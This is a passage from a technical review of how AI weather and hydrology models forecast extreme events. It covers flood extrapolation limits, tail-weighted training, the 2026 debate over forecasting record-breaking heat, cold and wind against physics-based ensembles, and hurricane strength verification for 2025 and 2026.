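Each output h lies between −1 and 1, whatever the rainfall, so the prediction can't exceed b plus the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Training can raise this limit by making the weights larger, but floods near it are so rare that they have little influence on the weights. Baste and colleagues also found that the network turned a smaller share of the rain into river flow as storms grew, whereas a soaked basin should shed a larger share. The gates that control what enters the memory kept out information about the extreme rain. A larger network and more varied data helped, but didn't reliably solve the problem.

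The two results are compatible. Frame and colleagues tested whether the LSTM predicted real floods better than the alternatives, and most of those floods were probably not far beyond the training range. Baste and colleagues tested whether its response made physical sense for storms far outside that range, where there are no observed floods for comparison. A ceiling of 73 mm a day is harmless for a river whose 100-year flood is 40 mm a day, but dangerous in a steep basin where 100 mm is possible. Networks trained on many rivers can also learn from floods elsewhere, much as FourCastNet did with cyclones, because a flow that is unprecedented on one river may be ordinary on another.

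Hybrid models use a neural network to set the parameters of a simple physical model, which then calculates the flow, so their predictions have no fixed upper limit. Acuña Espinoza and Loritz (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, found that hybrids performed about as well as LSTMs in most cases. In the most extreme cases, the hybrids had slightly lower errors and could produce higher peaks. The hybrid that Baste and colleagues tested also didn't show the shrinking response to heavier rain. An engineer might reasonably choose an LSTM to forecast next week's flood on a well-measured river, but should be more wary of using one to size a dam.

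### Training that pays more attention to the tail

When the training data contain some extremes, developers can give them more weight. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024), training on a threshold-weighted score improved forecasts of strong winds but made forecasts worse on average.

In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) compared this method with a direct penalty for poor tail calibration. They used 3-day wind forecasts for 124 UK weather stations and counted winds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme, which made up about 2.5% of the training observations. They corrected the output of a physics-based ensemble with three types of model: a simple linear formula, a neural network that predicts a bell curve cut off at zero, and a generative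 network that draws 250 possible wind speeds. They trained on 21 months of data and tested on the next 15.

After ordinary training on the CRPS, all three types were reasonably well calibrated overall but miscalibrated in the tail. The linear formula's tail was too light, and the more flexible networks did not solve the problem. Wessel and colleagues trained the neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had nearly the same average score, but some had fairly good tail calibration and others were severely wrong. A developer who trained one network and checked only its average score couldn't know whether its tail was well calibrated.

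The penalty combines the two parts of tail calibration, the frequency and the size of exceedances. It divides each exceedance's z value, which shows how far up the forecast's tail the wind fell, by the occurrence ratio. If both the frequency and the sizes are right, the results are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The penalty is the average distance from that even spread. When the penalty used the z values without accounting for frequency, the forecasts got much worse on every other measure.

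The table shows how each method changed the results compared with ordinary training.

| Model | Added to training | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.8% worse |
| Linear formula | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.1% worse |
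| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.1% worse |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 1.0% worse |
| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.2% worse |

The 187% increase was smaller in absolute terms than the improvement in the tail, because the linear formula was already so well calibrated overall. For the neural network, the threshold-weighted score did far better than the penalty. It is also the safer choice for the other two models, where it brought much of the improvement with almost no downside. Both additions made results more consistent across the 100 training runs. Where the tail was already well calibrated, the extra term could make its calibration slightly worse.

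There is a trade-off because these models can't represent the true distribution exactly. Their forecasts must contain some error, and the additions move that error away from strong winds. A model that could represent the true distribution exactly would get the best score by predicting that distribution, with or without the additions.

The results apply to winds that occur many times in the data. A wind of 12.5 metres per second, about 45 kilometres per hour, seldom does much damage. Wessel and colleagues wanted to test higher thresholds but had too little data. Since the penalty compares forecasts with observed extremes, it can't correct a model for storms that have never happened. Doing so would require assuming the shape of the distribution's tail, as Extreme Event Aware learning does.

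### A correction that made detection worse

Correcting a finished model instead of retraining it would save developers a lot of computing. Liu, Boy and Makkonen (2026) tried this with FourCastNet in *TailWeather*. They labelled heatwaves, cold waves, heavy rain and extreme wind in every ERA5 land cell for each day from 1981 to 2022, and drought for each month. A day counts as extremely windy, for example, when its wind exceeds the local 98th percentile for that time of year. They then left FourCastNet unchanged and trained a small extra network to correct its final forecasts, giving more weight to places and days with more extreme weather.

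The correction reduced the error in week-ahead wind speed forecasts by 30 to 55%, but it worsened the detection of extremes for every hazard tested, at every forecast length and in every test year. The largest drop was 0.45, for extreme wind one day ahead, on an index where 1 is perfect detection and 0 is guessing.

Liu and colleagues don't establish why this happened, but smoothing is a likely reason. The weights would not prevent smoothing, because the best forecast under a weighted squared error is still an average of the possible outcomes.

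They also compared six published systems, including a physics-based one, with their labels. A day ahead, the systems tended to predict too few temperature extremes but too many wind extremes. A correction that pushed every forecast towards the extremes would therefore improve forecasts of extreme heat but worsen forecasts of extreme wind. The correction experiment shows that developers can't count on better average accuracy to improve warnings, but it tested only one small network on an old model, so other corrections may still work.

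### Generating storms larger than those in the data

StormGen, which produces artificial storms for estimating flood risk, also passed a removal test, described in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. Its developers set a threshold for extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity and removed all 96 storm windows beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then gave StormGen the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and had it generate 32 possible continuations, or 3,072 in all.

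Many of the generated storms fell in the region from which the developers had removed all training examples, and some came close to the longest and most intense of the withheld storms. StormGen had no information about how long or intense each real storm became, but it did receive an instruction to generate a storm of an extreme type that the developers had defined from the training data.

The two models had different tasks, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the FourCastNet experiment. FourCastNet had to predict from the weather that a particular storm would become extreme. StormGen's instructions specified an extreme storm, so it only had to generate what one could look like. The boundary also applied to duration and intensity together, so StormGen's training data may have included equally intense storms that were shorter, and longer storms that were less intense. StormGen may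 therefore have been combining features from its training data.

The most important question for flood planning is how often such storms occur. Generating many of them shows that StormGen can do more than copy its training data, but an engineer who wants a 500-year rainfall level needs the right proportion of storms like Harvey among all storms. The 32 versions per storm can't provide that proportion, because the developers chose the starting points from storms they knew to be extreme.

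### Adding simulated extremes

Physics-based models can produce storms that nobody has observed, and they can do part of an AI model's work. Messori and colleagues describe a test on the July 2023 floods in North China, in which a detailed regional physics-based model took the weather at its borders from Pangu-Weather's forecasts. It gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the border conditions came from the US global physics-based model. This is one flood, but it suggests it is sensible for the AI to predict the large-scale weather and the physics-based model to calculate how much rain falls.

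Simulating rare events takes a lot of computing, because a model must simulate about 10,000 years to produce ten once-in-1,000-years events. Rare-event sampling reduces the computing needed. For example, an algorithm might run 100 simulated summers side by side and estimate every few days which of them are heading towards a severe heatwave. It copies those summers, with tiny changes so that the copies develop differently, and stops some of the others. If it turns one summer into four, each counts as a quarter of a summer in the final total. This weighting keeps the estimated probability of a heatwave right on average.

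The difficulty is guessing early which runs are promising. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) describes using an AI weather model's ensemble forecasts for this step while a physics-based climate model simulates the weather. The method produced once-in-1,000-year heatwaves with about a hundredth of the usual computation. The AI model only has to rank the runs, not predict the heatwave's strength correctly. Poor rankings make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. The probabilities still come from the climate model, so they will be wrong for the real world if that model is too hot or its heatwaves are too short.

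Researchers can then add simulated extremes to an AI model's training data. In a March 2026 conference talk, *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, Hassanzadeh reported that AI models could forecast very rare events accurately after retraining with just a few such events from a physics-based model. In the cyclone experiment, FourCastNet failed when it had no examples, and adding a few seems to repair such failures. Hassanzadeh proposes a cycle in which the AI guides the search for new extremes and then learns from the ones it finds.

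The cycle could also make an AI model predict extreme events too often. Rare-event sampling keeps simulated summers that are developing into severe heatwaves and drops many that began similarly but are not. If developers trained on the surviving runs and ignored the weights that correct for this selection, the model would greatly overestimate how often those early conditions lead to a severe heatwave.

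## The dispute over record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Researchers can also test AI models on extremes without retraining them, by checking their forecasts of records set after the training data ended. Between April and October 2026, several groups did this and reached opposite conclusions about whether AI or physics-based models forecast records better.

### The April 2026 test

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted a record whenever a land grid cell outside Antarctica was hotter, colder or windier in a later test year than in any ERA5 data for the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They counted each grid cell separately at two times of day. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one in 1,100 of that year's temperature values was a heat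 record.

Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast from its physics-based model. Over all the weather of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. On record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length, and its lead was largest for short forecasts. The results were similar for 2018 and when the researchers kept only the largest record of each month in each grid cell, so that a long heatwave counted once per cell.

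The AI models forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data. They expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble because the ensembles learn from the same data.

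The selection effect alone can make errors grow in this way, and one of the paper's own results also counts against a cap. The operational version of GraphCast finished its training on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year, 2020, yet the operational models' errors on that year's records followed the same pattern. Smoothing is therefore a more likely cause of GraphCast's shortfall than an inability to go beyond its training data.

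### Checks against the forecaster's dilemma

Because their main comparison used only records that were actually broken, Zhang and colleagues ran several checks for the forecaster's dilemma. In one, they raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by up to 1.5 times their usual variation. For each shift, they calculated the share of observed records that the model forecast and the share of its forecast records that occurred. This check counts false alarms and largely corrects for a model that always forecasts somewhat too low. HRES still did better than all three AI models.

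They also compared forecasts using only cases in which both HRES and operational GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had smaller errors. Choosing cases this way avoids the dilemma, but it leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to predict, and the check covers only one AI model.

A first reply, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, came in June. It used the same method to convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities, and found that GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records of pressure, temperature, wind and rain at every forecast length tested. But the method gives a nonzero probability only to values that occurred in the data used to fit it, so a weather service that fitted it to past weather would give every new record a probability of zero.

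The same paper summarises the study of 2022 records by Biegert and colleagues, which Zhang co-authored. The researchers started HRES and the AI models from the same data and checked them against the same data. HRES did best when they looked only at records that were broken. It led only at short forecast lengths when they scored the converted probabilities for the tail, and it came last at longer lengths when they used a squared error weighted towards the tail. The AI models' errors came mainly from missed records, while HRES's came mainly from false alarms, so the ranking depended on which mistake the score penalised more.

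### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that HRES simulates one course the weather could take, while GraphCast estimates the average of all possible courses. For more than 80% of the heat records broken in 2022, HRES had forecast a higher temperature than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble. By the reasoning of the April test, HRES would also be better than the ensemble, even though the ensemble uses the same physics and contains more information.

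They therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, testing the operational versions of WeatherNext 2 and GenCast against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The forecasts covered 2022 heat over land up to five days ahead. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. For the hottest 10% of values, WeatherNext 2's advantage was 23%. If its forecasts were capped near the old records, its advantage should have been smaller for records than for the hottest 10%, but it wasn't.

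The physics-based ensemble was too narrow, which is why so many records were hotter than all its members. At short forecast lengths, its spread was only 65–70% of its typical error, when the two should be equal. On 19 July 2022, London's temperature broke the local record and exceeded all 50 physics-based members in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours before. The AI ensembles, GenCast in particular, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

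The bell-curve correction that Wessel and colleagues applied to the physics-based ensemble improved its Brier score for records by 14%. This simple adjustment therefore produced a gain more than half as large as WeatherNext 2's advantage. The rest of the advantage is harder to attribute to a lack of correction, though weather services use more elaborate corrections. WeatherNext 2's advantage also varied by region. It was 31–32% over Asia but only 9–12% over Australia and the southern middle latitudes, where GenCast's was 1–2%.

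These results apply to AI models trained to produce a range of outcomes. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, made 50-member ensembles from deterministic models such as FuXi and GraphCast by slightly changing the starting conditions. These ensembles did worse than both ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and its AI ensemble.

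### Records broken by a wide margin

Van Velthoven and colleagues published the other October reply, which covers forecasts of cold and wind as well as heat, two to ten days ahead. They tested WeatherNext 2 and three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They measured how far values exceeded the 1979–2021 record in units of local variability. If a town's July record is 40 °C and its hottest July temperature typically varies by 1.5 °C from year to year, two units beyond the record is 43 °C.

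When scored against ERA5 with thresholds set at the old temperature records, all four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains were 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three AI ensembles were 16–19% better two days ahead, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse.

At two units beyond the record, the gain for two-day heat forecasts grew to 55–62%, while most of the gains for cold were smaller than at the record itself. For wind, ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of the physics-based ensemble at every margin up to two units and every forecast length, but U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 fell about 5% behind the ensemble in ten-day forecasts at two units.

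The 55–62% gain for heat is less impressive than it looks because only 28 of the 5,129 heat records were that extreme, and most of the gain came from days when no such event happened. The physics-based ensemble gave far too much probability to extreme records that did not occur, and the AI ensembles gave much less. On the 28 extreme records, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones by ordinary CRPS. Even when all heat records are counted, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's two-day gain came from cases where no record was broken.

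Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, and a town that prepares for heatwaves that don't come wastes money. But it is weak evidence that a system can forecast a disaster. The evidence for cold is better. Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles had lower tail errors than the physics-based ensemble on the 203 cold cases at two units, and WeatherNext 2's errors were about half as large.

### Which dataset counts as the truth

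Nobody measures the average temperature of a whole grid cell, so researchers must choose an estimate to treat as the truth. One option, ERA5, comes from an older version of ECMWF's physics-based model. The main alternative, HRES-fc0, is the estimated state of the atmosphere from which HRES starts each forecast. It comes from the model version in use at the time and has a much finer grid than ERA5, at 9 kilometres. Both datasets have some of the model's biases.

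The two datasets contain surprisingly different records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 were in both. A system that predicted HRES-fc0 perfectly would miss 49% of ERA5's records, and 60% of its forecast records would count as false alarms.

One reason is that the old records come from ERA5 in both cases, because there is no comparable historical archive of HRES-fc0, so any steady difference between the datasets makes records easier or harder to break. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that over tropical land, monthly maximum temperatures were about one unit of local variability lower in HRES-fc0 than in ERA5. The March 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan is clear in ERA5 but weak in HRES-fc0. But HRES-fc0 has many more heat records over mountains and coasts, where its finer grid matters most.

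In their main test, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against HRES-fc0. This is common practice because it avoids penalising a system for steady differences between its own dataset and another. But errors measured against different datasets aren't directly comparable. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 test on a coarser grid, checking every model against the same dataset. The table shows typical errors in two-day forecasts of the records found in ERA5, in °C for temperature and metres per second for wind.

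| Records and dataset used as truth | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat, HRES-fc0 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold, ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold, HRES-fc0 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind, ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind, HRES-fc0 | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For each kind of record, both rows use the same forecasts and events, but the AI models have smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold when checked against ERA5 and larger errors when checked against HRES-fc0. This reversal also appears for heat when both HRES and the AI model predicted a record, so selecting events by outcome doesn't explain it. HRES has the smallest errors on wind with either dataset. The share of correct warnings also depends heavily on the dataset. When GraphCast forecast a heat record two days ahead,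 it was right 74% of the time according to ERA5 and 40% according to HRES-fc0.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES-fc0 as the truth for every model, and HRES still outperformed them, so the April result doesn't rest only on mixed datasets. That test gives HRES some advantage, since its own model produced the dataset.

The results for AI ensembles also depend on which dataset is used as the truth. The three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble on the old heat records when scored against HRES-fc0. The operational ensembles tested by Wessel and colleagues, which had also trained on ECMWF's operational data, lost most of their advantage when scored against ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. An older GenCast trained only on ERA5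 clearly beat the physics-based ensemble in 2020 when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all when scored against HRES-fc0.

Weather stations provide a more independent check. Wessel and colleagues compared each of 5,778 stations with its own 1979–2017 records. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. This is the best evidence that AI models have an advantage on heat, although both ERA5 and HRES-fc0 use the station readings and many regions have few stations. That advantage may not extend to other kinds of weather. Messori and colleagues cite a comparison in which AI models did well when checked against ERA5 but had no advantage over physics-based models when checked against stations.

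In the station test, about half of the records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. This is partly because a grid cell averages over a wide area while a thermometer measures one spot. A city that issues heat warnings for its streets would need a local correction before relying on either kind of ensemble.

### Too few records or too many

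The two October replies seem to contradict each other about the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many. The two replies define the occurrence ratio in opposite ways, so the last row of the table converts both to forecast divided by observed.

| | Wessel and colleagues | Van Velthoven and colleagues |
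|---|---|---|
| Events counted | All heat records | Only those more than two units beyond the record |
| Truth | HRES-fc0 | ERA5 |
| Grid spacing | 0.25 degrees | 1.5 degrees |
| Forecast length | 3 days | 2 days |
| Time of day | Midnight UTC | Midnight and noon UTC |
| Published ratio | 1.48 | 8.31 |
| Forecast ÷ observed | 0.68 | 8.31 |

The most important difference is in which events are counted. Of every 1,000 heat records in the ERA5 data, about five were more than two units beyond the old record. Suppose 1,000 records occur, five of them this extreme, and an ensemble forecasts 680, 40 of them this extreme. Its ratio of forecast to observed records is 0.68 overall but 8 for the extreme ones. This could happen if the ensemble's spread is too narrow in most places but its forecasts are too warm in a few places where the temperature varies little from year to year. A small bias there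 is enough to put many forecasts more than two units beyond the record.

The choice of ground truth can't explain the ratio of 8.31, because HRES-fc0 contains even fewer cases of this kind than ERA5 on the same grid, 21 instead of 28. But for ordinary records, it can change whether HRES appears to forecast too many or too few. In 2020, HRES forecast 5,489 heat records two days ahead on the coarser grid. ERA5 had 7,754, for a ratio of 0.71, and HRES-fc0 had 4,102, for a ratio of 1.34. For wind, the same forecasts gave ratios of 1.66 with ERA5 and 0.87 with HRES-fc0.

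The three-day forecasts in the first column are all for midnight UTC, when it is night over most of the world's land. Physics-based models have long been poor at forecasting calm nights, when cold air settles near the ground, and Wessel and colleagues found the physics-based ensemble much better calibrated by day. The figure of 0.68 therefore probably overstates how much that ensemble underpredicts records in general.

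On the same scale, WeatherNext 2 had a ratio of 1.03 for heat records and GenCast had about 1.05, so their probabilities were nearly right on average. For heat more than two units beyond the record, the AI ensembles in the other study erred in both directions, but there were too few cases to show which error is more common.

### How far the studies agree

Nobody in the dispute defends using the raw output of a deterministic AI model to predict whether a record will fall. In the coarser 2020 data, ERA5 had 7,754 heat, 1,084 cold and 2,676 wind records. Ten days ahead, FuXi forecast 1,158, 19 and 38, while HRES forecast 4,874, 914 and 4,681. A forecaster who looked only at FuXi's map for the following week would almost never see a wind record coming. The disagreement is about whether such models miss records because they fail to extrapolate or because they predict the average. AI ensembles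 have succeeded on the same kind of event, which makes the second explanation more likely, at least for records just beyond the old limit.

In a November 2026 review of 73 studies, Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still have the advantage on record-breaking weather. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, so it excludes both October replies. Only a handful of the studies examine records explicitly, and almost all tests of this kind have used deterministic AI models, so the conclusion applies mostly to those models. Messori and colleagues describe the evidence as narrow, call for independent tests of AI ensembles and mention contrasting results in unpublished work.

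The events in the review show that the answer can depend on which property of the event matters. When a cold front crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, the temperature in some places fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than the physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce its sharp temperature contrast. For the heatwave in northern China in June 2023, an AI ensemble gave better probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble, though the average forecast of both was too cool in the north-east.

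There is fairly strong evidence that the leading AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat in 2022. Two groups found this with different methods, and station data support it. But both groups tested WeatherNext 2 against the same physics-based ensemble in the same year, so their results are closer to one test than to two. ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid, which may have narrowed the gap. The evidence for cold comes from one study of one year.

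The question remains open for wind. HRES had smaller errors than the deterministic AI models on observed wind records, regardless of which dataset served as the truth. But when both HRES and an AI model predicted a wind record, the AI model was closer to ERA5. Results for AI ensembles ranged from a clear gain to a clear loss. Both replies also leave out rain, and their data can't show gusts or the peak winds of small storms.

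Which system is more useful also depends on the user. Messori and colleagues describe a study of extreme temperatures and winds in which HRES caught more events and was more useful to users whose precautions cost little compared with their losses. ECMWF's deterministic AI model raised fewer false alarms and was more useful to users whose precautions are expensive.

### Local records and global records

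Record-breaking events are more common than they sound. In a stable climate, the largest of 40 independent yearly values is equally likely to fall in any of the 40 years. After 39 years of data, a given place therefore has a 1 in 40 chance of breaking its January heat record the next year, and the same chance for every other month. It should set a new monthly heat record about once every three years, and warming makes these records more frequent. The tests have so many cases partly because most of the records are modest.

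Most of these records are also well within the range of temperatures in an AI model's training data. Suppose a town's hottest May temperature is 29 °C, but the town often reaches 35 °C in July. A May day of 30 °C is a record, but the model has trained on many hotter days there and elsewhere. Models can use what they learned from storms in other regions, as with the Dubai rain, and the same probably applies to heat. The success of AI ensembles on local records is therefore good evidence that their skill extends beyond local limits, but it is little evidence of how well they would forecast weather that has no precedent anywhere.

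*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* also tests all-time local records, which are higher than the values of any month. The ranking of the models hardly changed. But a temperature that sets an all-time record in Norway is still ordinary for a summer day in Spain.

Only the hottest deserts and the coldest places on Earth can produce a temperature outside the global range. Elsewhere, the combination of conditions is new. The heat in the Pacific Northwest in 2021 would have been unremarkable in the Sahara, but the weather pattern that produced it was rare. Messori and colleagues report that in one study of that event, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES at individual locations but worse over the whole region and period. HRES did worse than the AI models on the sharp cooling that followed.

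The April paper and both October replies define records place by place, so none of them separates events that have close counterparts elsewhere from events that have none. Messori and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for events inside and outside the range of the training data. That would require measuring how unusual the whole state of the atmosphere is, because a local thermometer reading can't show whether the training data include similar weather. It would also require many more events, since weather without a close counterpart anywhere is much rarer than a broken monthly record.

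## How AI models have forecast the strength of real storms, 2023 to 2026

When researchers test models on past weather, they choose the events, the scores and the dataset they treat as the truth. Forecasts of live storms leave less room for choice, because forecasters publish them before anyone knows the outcome, and after each season the US National Hurricane Center scores its own forecasts by the same rules. The National Weather Service says the Center first used AI weather models in live forecasting in 2025, after testing them with partner organisations.

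### Track and strength

A cyclone's track depends mostly on ordinary large-scale winds, which is why the FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones still forecast their tracks correctly. A cyclone's strength depends heavily on a ring of thunderstorms around its centre, which may cover only a few cells of a 31-kilometre grid. Strength is the extreme part of these events, and a model that forecasts tracks well can still be useless for forecasting strength.

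Forecasters measure a storm's strength by its highest one-minute average wind near the surface, in knots. A knot is about half a metre per second, and Category 5 begins at 137 knots. Forecasters call intensification rapid when winds rise by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, which can leave a coast that expected a modest storm with little time to prepare.

### The 2025 season

*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts with the models its forecasters used. The table gives average errors. A model has skill if it beats the baseline, a simple statistical forecast based only on the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms.

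| Average error in 2025 | Days ahead | Official forecast | Google DeepMind | ECMWF physics-based | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track, Atlantic (km) | 1 | 58 | 49 | 70 | 164 |
| | 3 | 151 | 123 | 190 | 544 |
| | 5 | 312 | 321 | 323 | 794 |
| Track, eastern Pacific (km) | 1 | 51 | 51 | 65 | 133 |
| | 3 | 97 | 84 | 131 | 428 |
| | 5 | 207 | 162 | 252 | 748 |
| Strength, Atlantic (knots) | 1 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
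| | 3 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| | 5 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 37.3 |
| Strength, eastern Pacific (knots) | 1 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| | 3 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| | 5 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 24.3 |

DeepMind's model had clearly smaller track errors than the official forecast up to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and from two to five days ahead in the Pacific. Its strength forecasts were as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and 9 to 23% worse in the Pacific. ECMWF's physics-based model had little or no skill on strength in either ocean, so it is a poor benchmark for strength forecasts. The Center relies more on regional hurricane models with much finer grids, and one of these had an average error of 12.0 knots five days ahead in the Pacific, the best in the comparison.

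These figures measure the accuracy of the average forecast from DeepMind's ensemble. They show how the model ranks against the alternatives, but not whether Category 5 hurricanes occur about 10% of the time when the model gives them a 10% chance. Much of the sample is weak storms, which are easier to forecast.

The 2025 Atlantic season was unusually hard to forecast. It had only five hurricanes, but three of them reached Category 5, a total only 2005 has exceeded. Errors in the official strength forecasts from 60 hours onwards were 40 to 50% larger than the average of the previous five years, and the baseline's errors grew even more. Five days ahead, the official forecasts were too weak by 8.8 knots on average, compared with 1.6 knots from 2020 to 2024. Part of that shortfall is probably a selection effect, because even well-calibrated forecasts tend to look too weak in a season with unusually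 many extreme storms.

The Center also scored forecasts of rapid intensification from 2023 to 2025. It divided the number of correct warnings by the number of times rapid intensification either happened or was forecast, so false alarms lowered the score. The official forecasts scored higher than every model shown. But the comparison covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so false alarms about other storms did not lower any score.

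### Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. According to slides by the US weather agency NOAA, the National Hurricane Center predicted five days before landfall that Melissa would strengthen rapidly into a Category 4 hurricane. Four days before landfall, it forecast a major hurricane over western Jamaica, and its predicted position was off by only 20 kilometres. DeepMind's model predicted Melissa's track better than any other single model, and the company says it helped the Center predict the rapid intensification.

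However, Melissa reached Category 5, and every system in one later comparison, including DeepMind's, underforecast its peak. The forecast was a success for a Jamaican official deciding whether to order an evacuation, but its maximum wind was too low for an engineer who needed that figure.

Melissa draws attention only because the disaster happened, so it can't show how often such forecasts are right. Other forecasts that season were too high. The Center predicted strengthening in Hurricane Jerry that did not occur, and DeepMind's model forecast a peak for Typhoon Fung-Wong about 25 knots above the actual 115.

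### Training on storm records

*Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues, 2025) reports that reanalyses such as ERA5 underestimate the strength of cyclones by more than their coarse grids alone would explain.

Google DeepMind added the records of almost 5,000 observed cyclones to the nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data it used to train WeatherNext Cyclones, according to its *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* in August. The model forecasts each storm's position, peak wind and wind extent along with the global weather. It can predict a 150-knot wind even if no cell of its 28-kilometre grid contains one, because it has learned which weather patterns accompany winds that strong in the storm records. It also produces an ensemble of possible forecasts, so it doesn't have to average a strong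 storm with a weak one.

On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind extent were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its advantage was smaller in live use in 2025, though the comparisons differ. The *Nature* test compared it with other models, while the official forecast combines many models with human judgement. The Center also needs guidance before its deadline, so when a model's latest forecast arrives too late, it uses the one from 6 or 12 hours earlier, shifted to match the storm's current position and strength. The 2025 model therefore appears under several names, including FNV3 for the original and GDMI for the Center's adjusted version, according to Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*.

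The model forecasts strength well on a grid about a hundred times coarser than those of traditional hurricane models, and a smaller version with 111-kilometre cells also does well. Meteorologists had thought that accurate strength forecasts needed very fine grids, and Google DeepMind describes why the coarser ones work as an open research question. The answer matters for the rarest storms because, if the model infers peak winds from patterns around past storms, its forecasts for a storm unlike any in the records depend on whether those patterns still hold.

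The system produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.1%, the chance that no forecast in a perfect ensemble includes it falls from 95% to 37%. The larger ensemble will almost never miss a 1% outcome. But the extra forecasts reduce only random error. If the model produces rapid intensification too rarely, a larger ensemble will still underestimate its probability.

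### The 2026 season

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Five days ahead, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the Center's, but its strength forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones. The best strength forecasts came from HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their recent biases.

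This half-season provides little evidence about Atlantic extremes. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) notes that the Atlantic had no hurricane until 7 October, the latest start in the satellite era, so every hurricane in Lowry's September figures was in the Pacific. The Pacific produced three Category 5 storms over the whole season. The strongest, Polo, had a central pressure of 892 hectopascals, the second lowest on record in the eastern Pacific. It formed after the September cut-off.

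Emergency managers need forecasts that are stable as well as accurate. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, had by far the smallest track errors but jumped around at first. The Center changes its forecasts gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy, because a county can't keep ordering and canceling evacuations every six hours.

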